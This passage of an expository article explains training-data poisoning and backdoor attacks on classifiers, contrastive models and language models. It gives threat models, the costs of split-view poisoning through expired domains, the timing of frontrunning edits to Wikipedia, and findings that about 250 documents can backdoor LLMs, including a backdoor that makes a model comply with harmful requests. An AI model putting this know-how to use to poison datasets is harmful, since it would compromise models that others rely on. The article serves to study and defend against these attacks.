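# Training-data poisoning: supervised and contrastive backdoors, and what defenders can assume about attackers

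## Training-data poisoning, supervised learning and contrastive learning

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to modify the model directly, because the victim's own training on the poisoned data produces the behaviour.

A model, for this purpose, is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by making a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible on average over many examples. Write $D$ for the clean examples and $P$ for the poison set. The developer means to train on $D$ and in fact trains on both together:

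$$\theta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D \cup P|} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta; z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $z$ is one training example, $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss on that example, $|D \cup P|$ is the number of examples in the combined set, and $\theta^{\star}$ is the parameters at the end of training. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, $P$ contains the altered versions and $D$ no longer contains the originals.

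The attacker controls only $P$ in that formula. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, therefore write poisoning as two nested optimisation problems: the attacker looks for the $P$ whose resulting $\theta^{\star}$ best serves the attack, while the victim picks $\theta^{\star}$ by minimising an ordinary loss. Solving this properly takes a lot of compute, because each candidate $P$ requires a new training run, so many attackers avoid it. Stamping one fixed pattern on some examples, for instance, requires no optimisation, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) warn in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that this simpler method may work less well and be easier to detect.

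The threat is older than modern deep learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Cinà and colleagues also count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning; it learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it.

### What the attacker is after

Surveys sort poisoning attacks by goal, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same three groups as the 2022 survey. A street-sign classifier illustrates how the groups differ.

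In indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general, so that it often confuses stop signs with speed limits, for example. Early attackers on spam filters did this by sending spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail. Anyone who measures the model's accuracy will notice this kind of attack. At least one exception, which Cinà and colleagues call sponge poisoning, slows the model down without changing its answers.

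Targeted poisoning aims to make a model err on one chosen input, or a handful. For example, the model might misread one particular photograph of a stop sign but handle every other photograph normally. The attacker does not need to alter that photograph when the model is in use, but must know in advance which photograph will be used.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present in the input and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger can be a small image patch, a change in the image's frequencies, or a phrase. Any stop sign with the right sticker on it now comes out as a speed limit. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, write the goal for a model $h$ as two conditions:

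$$h(x^{\star}) = t \quad \text{for every triggered input } x^{\star}, \qquad h(x) = y \quad \text{for every clean input } x \text{ of true class } y$$

where $t$ is the target class, the answer the attacker wants. A backdoor costs the attacker something that the other two goals do not, because somebody has to put the trigger into the input later on. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test inputs. In exchange the attacker gets a switch that works on inputs nobody had thought of at training time.

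Some attacks fall outside this scheme. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes poisoning that makes a model leak private information about other people's training data rather than misclassify inputs.

### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a trained model. Its maker searches for a weakness that an honestly trained model happens to have. A triggered input is also altered, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker created by poisoning the training data, so the same sticker should have little or no effect on a model trained on $D$ alone.

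Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes while in use, such as a web page or an email. It works because these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so its effect ends once the text is no longer in the model's input. The same web page could in principle poison a model if a crawler collects it for training, or act as a prompt injection if a deployed assistant retrieves it.

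In a model-release attack, the attacker trains the compromised model and then publishes it or hands it to a customer. NIST classifies this as model poisoning. The attacker chooses the data, the loss, the length of training and, if necessary, the individual parameters. This gives far more control than slipping examples into someone else's dataset, so a result from a model-release attack, such as a backdoor that is very hard to remove, does not show that a data poisoner could achieve the same.

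### Encoder, classifier and the supervised loss

Many models have two parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder $f$ turns an input into a vector of features, which is a list of numbers that describes the input. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this list has 2,048 entries. The classifier $g$ turns the features into a class. The whole model is $h = g \circ f$, which applies $f$ and then $g$.

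In supervised learning every training example carries a label, and training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an input $x$ with label $y$ it is

$$\ell(h(x), y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $y$ and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is true. Suppose the poison set holds photographs of stop signs with a sticker, all labelled "speed limit". The loss on those examples becomes small only when the model answers "speed limit" to them, and the sticker is the one thing that sets them apart from ordinary stop signs.

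### Contrastive learning

Labels are expensive. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) mentions an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Contrastive learning does not need labels. It trains only the encoder, which learns to place the features of matching items close together and those of other items far apart.

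For unlabelled images the matches come from augmentation: random changes to an image that leave its subject recognisable. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR that uses random cropping, colour distortion and blur. Two augmented views of one image form a positive pair. A view of one image and a view of a different image form a negative pair. With a batch of $N$ images there are $2N$ views, so each positive pair comes with $2(N-1)$ negatives; at the largest batch they tried, 8,192 images, that makes 16,382. (Not every method in this family needs negatives. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, point out that one called BYOL manages without explicit ones.)

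The choice of augmentations affects the quality of the learned features. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind, the network could match the positive pairs almost perfectly but still learned poor features. They suspect that, because two crops of one photograph tend to share colours, the network can match them by colour and ignore the subject. Distorting the colours prevents this shortcut. A trigger can act as the same kind of shortcut if it survives the augmentations.

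The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, and which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes as widely used. For one view $x$ it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(x, x^{+})/\tau\right)}{\exp\left(s(x, x^{+})/\tau\right) + \sum_{x^{-} \in N_x} \exp\left(s(x, x^{-})/\tau\right)}$$

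- $x^{+}$ is the other view of the same image, and $N_x$ is the set of negatives $x^{-}$, the views of other images.
- $s(x, x')$ is the cosine similarity of the features $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.
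- $\exp$ is the exponential function, which makes every term positive.

The fraction is the probability, given $x$, that the model assigns to the true partner among the candidates. InfoNCE is therefore cross-entropy again, with the candidates in place of classes.

Take an invented case with one positive, two negatives and $\tau = 0.5$. Let the negatives have similarities 0.2 and −0.1 to $x$. Divided by the temperature these become 0.4 and −0.2, and their exponentials are 1.49 and 0.82. Suppose the positive pair starts at a similarity of 0.3. Its term is $\exp(0.6) = 1.82$, the fraction is $1.82 / (1.82 + 1.49 + 0.82) = 0.44$, and the loss is $-\log 0.44 = 0.82$. Now move the pair closer and leave the negatives where they are:

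| Similarity of the positive pair | Its exponential term | Probability of the true match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

For comparison, an encoder that could not tell the three candidates apart would have a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10. Pushing the negatives away also lowers the loss. If both drop to −0.5 while the positive pair stays at 0.9, the loss falls further, to 0.11. Lowering the temperature puts more weight on the nearer negative, which has 1.8 times the weight of the farther one at $\tau = 0.5$ and 20 times at $\tau = 0.1$.

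The matching items can also be an image and its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. True image-caption pairs are positives, and all wrong pairings within the batch are negatives. The loss measures how well each image is matched to its caption and each caption to its image.

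### From encoder to working classifier

A contrastive encoder outputs embeddings rather than class labels. Someone, often not the party that trained the encoder, has to build a classifier on top of it, and there are three common ways to do this.

A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features, using the task's labelled examples. Full fine-tuning uses those examples to update every parameter, including the encoder's. Both methods produce a downstream classifier, meaning one built on an encoder's features for a particular task.

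*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten benchmarks. Full fine-tuning did slightly better on data like the training data (85% accuracy against 83%) but clearly worse on data from elsewhere (59% against 66%). The paper did not study backdoors, but its explanation is relevant to them. It proved that in a simplified two-layer linear network, fine-tuning changes the encoder only along directions that occur in the fine-tuning data. A victim's clean data will normally not contain the trigger, so full fine-tuning is not guaranteed to change the part of the encoder that responds to it. It might still do so, because real networks are not linear.

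Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean training a classifier on top of fixed features, which is closer to linear probing. This leaves the encoder unchanged, so a backdoor in the encoder that survives it may not survive training that updates the encoder.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples, but it needs a text encoder like CLIP's. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and encodes it. The predicted class is the one whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

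### Two routes to a backdoor

How an attacker can plant a backdoor depends on whether the training data has labels. If it does, the attacker can tie the trigger to a label, and ordinary training on that label produces a supervised backdoor. If it doesn't, the attacker can plant a contrastive backdoor by making the encoder place triggered inputs close to the features of the target class, so that a downstream classifier someone else builds later will assign them to that class. Carlini and Terzis consider this harder, because the attacker can only influence the features and must hope that a classifier they don't control makes the intended mistake. Captioned data falls between the two cases. An attacker can write the name of the target class into a caption, much like a false label, but the caption still acts only through the features. Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of backdoor also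 look different inside the trained model, which matters for detecting them.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a test set has ten equally common classes and the testers add the trigger to every image, including those already in the target class, even a perfect model that ignores the trigger will have an ASR of 10%. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify a single input, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 poisoned models and measured the share that misclassified it.

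Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It measures how well the attack is hidden, because a developer who tests the model on ordinary data won't see how it responds to the trigger. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had a statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy.

Language models write text instead of choosing a class, so ASR and clean accuracy have to be defined differently for them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Their ASR is the share of triggered outputs that switch, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that don't. They added a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of outputs that don't switch when the prompt contains a phrase similar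 to the trigger. A low score would mean the backdoor is imprecise and ordinary users might set it off by accident.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, $|P| / (|D| + |P|)$, where $P$ is the poisoned data and $D$ is the clean data. Li and colleagues instead divide by the clean data alone, $|P| / |D|$. The two definitions give nearly the same result when there is one poisoned example for every 99 clean ones (1% and 1.01%), but they give 50% and 100% when there are equal numbers of each.

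The same number of poisoned examples can also give very different poisoning rates, depending on the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the training data of language models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters and a correspondingly larger training set.

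## What an attacker can control, and how much data it takes

Two hundred and fifty documents are a tiny share of a language model's training text, but an attacker still has to get them into it. How hard that is depends on the attacker. Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Two attackers who both want a backdoor may differ greatly in what they know and can change, so an attack that works for one may be infeasible for the other.

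### Separate powers

Some attackers can change a model's inputs, the images or texts it trains on. For example, a website's owner can change any picture on the site.

Many attackers can supply training inputs but cannot control the labels or captions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy cited earlier (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus software supplies the label. Such an attacker is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which every label is still correct. Dirty-label poisoning, which uses wrong labels, requires control over them. Clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

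Some attackers can add examples, while others can only replace existing ones. A person who publishes a new web page adds an example if a crawler happens to collect the page. A person who takes over an old page already on a dataset's list replaces an example, and doesn't need a crawler to find the page. Attackers might also delete examples, but Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all the literature deals with adding or replacing them.

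How much data an attacker can poison usually depends on money and effort. The poison has to be in place when somebody collects the data, and its effect can depend on whether it comes early or late in training.

An attacker who knows the victim's architecture, loss and augmentations can train a similar model, try several poison sets on it and keep the best one. According to Fendley and colleagues, many data-poisoning papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An attacker without that knowledge may do worse than those papers suggest.

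Control of training, or of the finished parameters, is the greatest power an attacker can have, and it gives them most of the others. This control distinguishes a model-release attack from data poisoning.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models such as classifiers. Their list also covers attacks other than poisoning, so it only loosely matches the powers above.

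| Power | Closest entry in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Changing inputs | Training data control |
| Changing labels or captions | Label limit, which marks attackers who lack this power |
| Adding or replacing examples | Training data control |
| Amount | No separate entry |
| Timing | Only the stage of the attack: training or deployment |
| Knowledge of the training method | A separate scale from white-box (full knowledge) through gray-box to black-box (little or none) |
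| Control of training or parameters | Source code control and model control |

The table omits two capabilities that involve the finished model. Testing data control lets a backdoor attacker add the trigger to an input, and query access lets an attacker send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

For generative models, the NIST list has four entries: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control means control over documents that the model reads while in use, which is how prompt injection works. Labels no longer have their own entry. Model control includes access to a public fine-tuning service, although a customer of such a service may supply only data.

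"Training data control" covers very different attackers, from a company that supplies an entire labelled dataset to a vandal whose edit to one Wikipedia article lasts ten minutes. Most practical questions about poisoning are about how these attackers differ.

### Split-view poisoning

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can modify the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do this. Their attacker is unskilled, has little money and knows nothing about the dataset beyond what its maintainers have published.

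Large image-caption datasets such as LAION-400M usually list a web address and a caption for each image instead of including the image itself, because storing and distributing hundreds of millions of images would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers visited them.

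In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a URL returns after the dataset's maintainers have visited it, so people who download the dataset later get different images from the ones the maintainers saw. The simplest way is to buy an expired domain. The attacker then controls what every later visitor receives and doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

This attacker controls images but not captions. The captions are in the published list, which the attacker cannot edit or extend.

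To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up its domains from two locations in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For LAION-400M that comes to about 41,000 images, or nearly 700 per dollar. For $1,000, they put the share at 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets. (The table in the 2024 version of the paper has somewhat lower figures for the same ten, from 0.01% to 0.61%.)

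Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.71% in LAION-400M, from 2021. Even a new dataset can be exposed. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day it was released, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains collected first had expired by then.

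A lapsed domain is only useful to an attacker if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They answered every image request with a "not found" message, so nobody received poisoned data. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six, and if those images made up at least half of the address's requests to the domains. Even by this strict count, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

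They also tested whether controlling only the images is enough to affect a model. Working on a private copy of LAION-400M, they chose ten target classes. For each class, they took 1,000 captions that already named it and whose images were on domains they could have bought. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. One CLIP-style model trained on the altered dataset assigned six of the ten pictures to the intended wrong class.

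A parallel test in the same model paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset flagged as unsafe. An image safety filter that uses CLIP features then wrongly blocked nine of them. Each picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

These were targeted attacks on particular pictures, not backdoors, and the results come from a single training run. They still show that an attacker who can't control captions can succeed, but only with targets for which suitable captions already exist on cheap domains.

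### Frontrunning poisoning

Other datasets are distributed as finished copies. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site. Instead, it publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train language models on these snapshots. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably not reach a snapshot.

In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before the copying process reaches it. Editors may revert the edit a few minutes later, but it stays in the snapshot. Brief control of the page is enough because the process copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, which makes its timing predictable. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach an article.

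The attack fails if the edit comes after the copy or if editors revert it before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated both risks from 18 months of edit records and concluded that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found that 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

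They made no edits themselves, so they estimated these figures from records. They also expect that editing limits and IP address bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Still, Souly and colleagues calculate that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text for language models, far more than their own attacks needed.

### Hashes and delays

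A well-known remedy for split-view poisoning is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Dataset maintainers can compute the hash of each image when they first collect it and publish the hashes with the list. The download software then recomputes the hashes and discards every image that doesn't match.

Checking each image against its hash blocks the attack completely if the maintainers computed the hashes before the attacker arrived, but it also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues tried it on CC3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hash. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that passes the check.

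Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles from an edit at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day, then apply the corrections that trusted editors made during that day. Editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in the snapshot to about a fifth. Both methods work less well for languages with few editors.

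Six datasets adopted the hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional too because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of their paper, had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the 2024 version of the paper reports no change in how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were still recommending hash checks to developers as a basic precaution.

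The conference reviewers objected that split-view poisoning reveals no new weakness because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection is missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points seem fair, since the defence is old and simple but dataset maintainers had mostly not used it.

Even with better adoption, hashes would only show that a file has not changed since the maintainers collected it, so they would not protect against poison that was already there. General web crawls such as Common Crawl have no trusted earlier copy to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, but they leave the details to future work.

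### A fixed number of documents

How much data an attacker must plant is a separate question from how much they can reach. Earlier work on language models usually expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

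The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 50 on average (a geometric mean). Gibberish is improbable, so it has a high perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

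With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The experiments included no number in between, so the minimum needed could be anywhere from 101 to 250. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

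$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} = \frac{4.2 \times 10^{5}}{2.6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00016\%$$

If an attack needed a fixed share of the data, the attacker would have to plant more documents for larger models. The last column of the table shows how many documents would keep the share at 0.0035%, as in the smallest model's data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
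|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

In every row, 250 documents were enough. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

The amount of clean text seems to matter little in itself, because the runs with half and double the text also gave similar results while model size stayed the same. The table alone can't show this, since its larger models also have larger training sets. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text.

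In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, and the backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, but the attack needed more of them in total when many shared a batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates.

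Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then searched for a simple formula that fits the results and arrived at

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. For an ASR of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The dataset grows a hundredfold and the attacker needs four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the weak dependence on $n$ is visible in the raw results too. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned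 examples to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### What happens after the poison stops

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate (ASR) slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In another run, with poison added near the end of pretraining, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, which means that each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before.

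When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, continuing on 100,000 clean examples removed the backdoor almost entirely, leaving an attack success rate near zero.

Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the ASR to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for the Pythia model. The defender had an advantage in this test, because they knew exactly which behaviour to train away. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives, and they write that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

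Because the effect of poison fades, an attacker also benefits from controlling when the model trains on it. In fine-tuning runs whose learning rate (the size of each update) shrank over time, poison worked best when spread evenly. Poison placed only at the beginning was mostly ineffective because later clean training undid its effect, and poison placed only at the end was ineffective because the updates had become too small. Someone who plants documents on the web can't choose when the model trains on them, but a developer who shuffles the data will spread them out anyway.

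### Counts and percentages

A poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. An estimate that outsiders control less than 0.01% of the training text, for example, does not rule out poisoning. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.01% is 26 million tokens, or about 15,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is about 60 times the 250 that their attack required. Doubling the dataset with more text from the web halves the share that 250 poisoned documents make up, but they work about as well, and the attacker has twice as many places to put them.

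The required number of poisoned examples can differ from 250, though, partly because it depends on the training method. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for an attack success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. The planted behaviours were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, and compliance with requests the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a backdoor in an agent that takes harmful actions only in certain situations, needs more examples. They trained no model above 13 billion parameters from scratch, so any claim about much larger models is an extrapolation.

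Their attacker is also fairly powerful, writing every word of the poisoned documents. Someone who buys lapsed domains has less freedom because they can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images per target but tested only one number of images and one dataset size, so their experiment can't show whether a fixed number is also enough for image-caption models.

### Attempts on real systems

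Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases of poisoning, but the evidence that the attack changed a deployed system varies between them. It is clearest for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour changed in public on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took Tay down within a day.

At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their later messages through. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as attempts and don't report how much spam got past the filter as a result. In the third case, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would misclassify that family. The account comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and Vassilev and colleagues give no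 figures for the effect.

All three systems kept learning from new data that outsiders could send them, and the attackers acted after the systems were in use. As described, none of the three cases involved a hidden trigger or a dataset collected from the web.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning on web datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC3M they found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. Their latest copy of LAION-400M dated from August 2022. The search would also have missed an attacker who published new pages instead of buying old domains.

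The NIST taxonomy dates from March 2025, so it doesn't cover attacks since then. Any record of attacks is also likely to miss backdoors. Tay's users could see that something was wrong, but a model with a working backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, so its operator may never have an incident to report.

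## Backdoors taught through labels

To plant a supervised backdoor, an attacker puts the trigger on some training examples and makes sure that all of them carry the same label. As before, $x^{\star}$ is a triggered input and $t$ is the target class. A victim who trains on clean examples $D$ and poisoned examples $P$ then unknowingly minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x^{\star},\,t)\in P}\ell(h(x^{\star}),t), \qquad \lambda=\frac{|P|}{|D|}$$

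This is the average loss over all the data, split into a clean part and a poisoned part and rescaled by a constant. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned part counts. An attacker who can only poison data must poison more examples to raise it, whereas one who controls training can choose any value. If one example in a hundred is poisoned, $\lambda$ is about 0.01. That can be enough to implant the backdoor. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so a model with enough parameters can make both losses small with little trade-off between them.

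### Wrong labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the triggered examples a false label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks. The attacker in that paper is a company that trains a model for a customer, so this is a model-release attack. However, the company plants the backdoor mainly through the data. It copies some training images, adds the trigger to them and labels them with the target class.

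Gu and colleagues first tested backdoors on images of handwritten digits, using a tiny mark in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a model mistake one digit for another. Each time, the model gave the intended wrong answer on at least 99.9% of images with the mark, and its error rate on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of US road signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. Depending on the sticker, the detector read 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average clean accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honest model. The attack wasn't always well hidden, though. With one sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might notice. (A weaker form of the backdoor also survived when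 Gu and colleagues retrained part of the network on Swedish signs.)

In some of the digit experiments they also changed the training settings, so their results don't show what poisoned data can do alone. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack with an ordinary training procedure. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and found that poisoning 75 of those images, or 0.15%, was enough for the attack to work.

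Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, a different group from the SimCLR researchers, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add a few examples but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data. Their blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image:

$$x^{\star} = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Here $k$ is a fixed pattern of the same size as the image, and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. At $\alpha = 0.2$, each pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths original image. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, since somebody may inspect them, and make it stronger when using the backdoor.

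They tested this on face recognition, with about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. They added 115 faces blended with random noise at $\alpha = 0.2$, all labelled as one target person. The model then identified 97.4% of other faces as that person when the same noise was blended into them at $\alpha = 0.5$. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 53.7% at 0.2 and 1.8% at 0.1. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without the poison.

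Real glasses also worked as a trigger, but more reliably for some people than for others. With one pair of sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough to fool the model on every photograph of two of the five volunteers, but 200 were not enough to do so for the other three.

Even dirty-label attacks need a minimum number of poisoned images. In *TARE* (2026), ten images with a BadNets trigger raised the attack success rate by only 0.09 percentage points compared with a model that had never seen the trigger. Ten images with a blended trigger raised it by about 11 points.

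### Why a false label teaches the trigger

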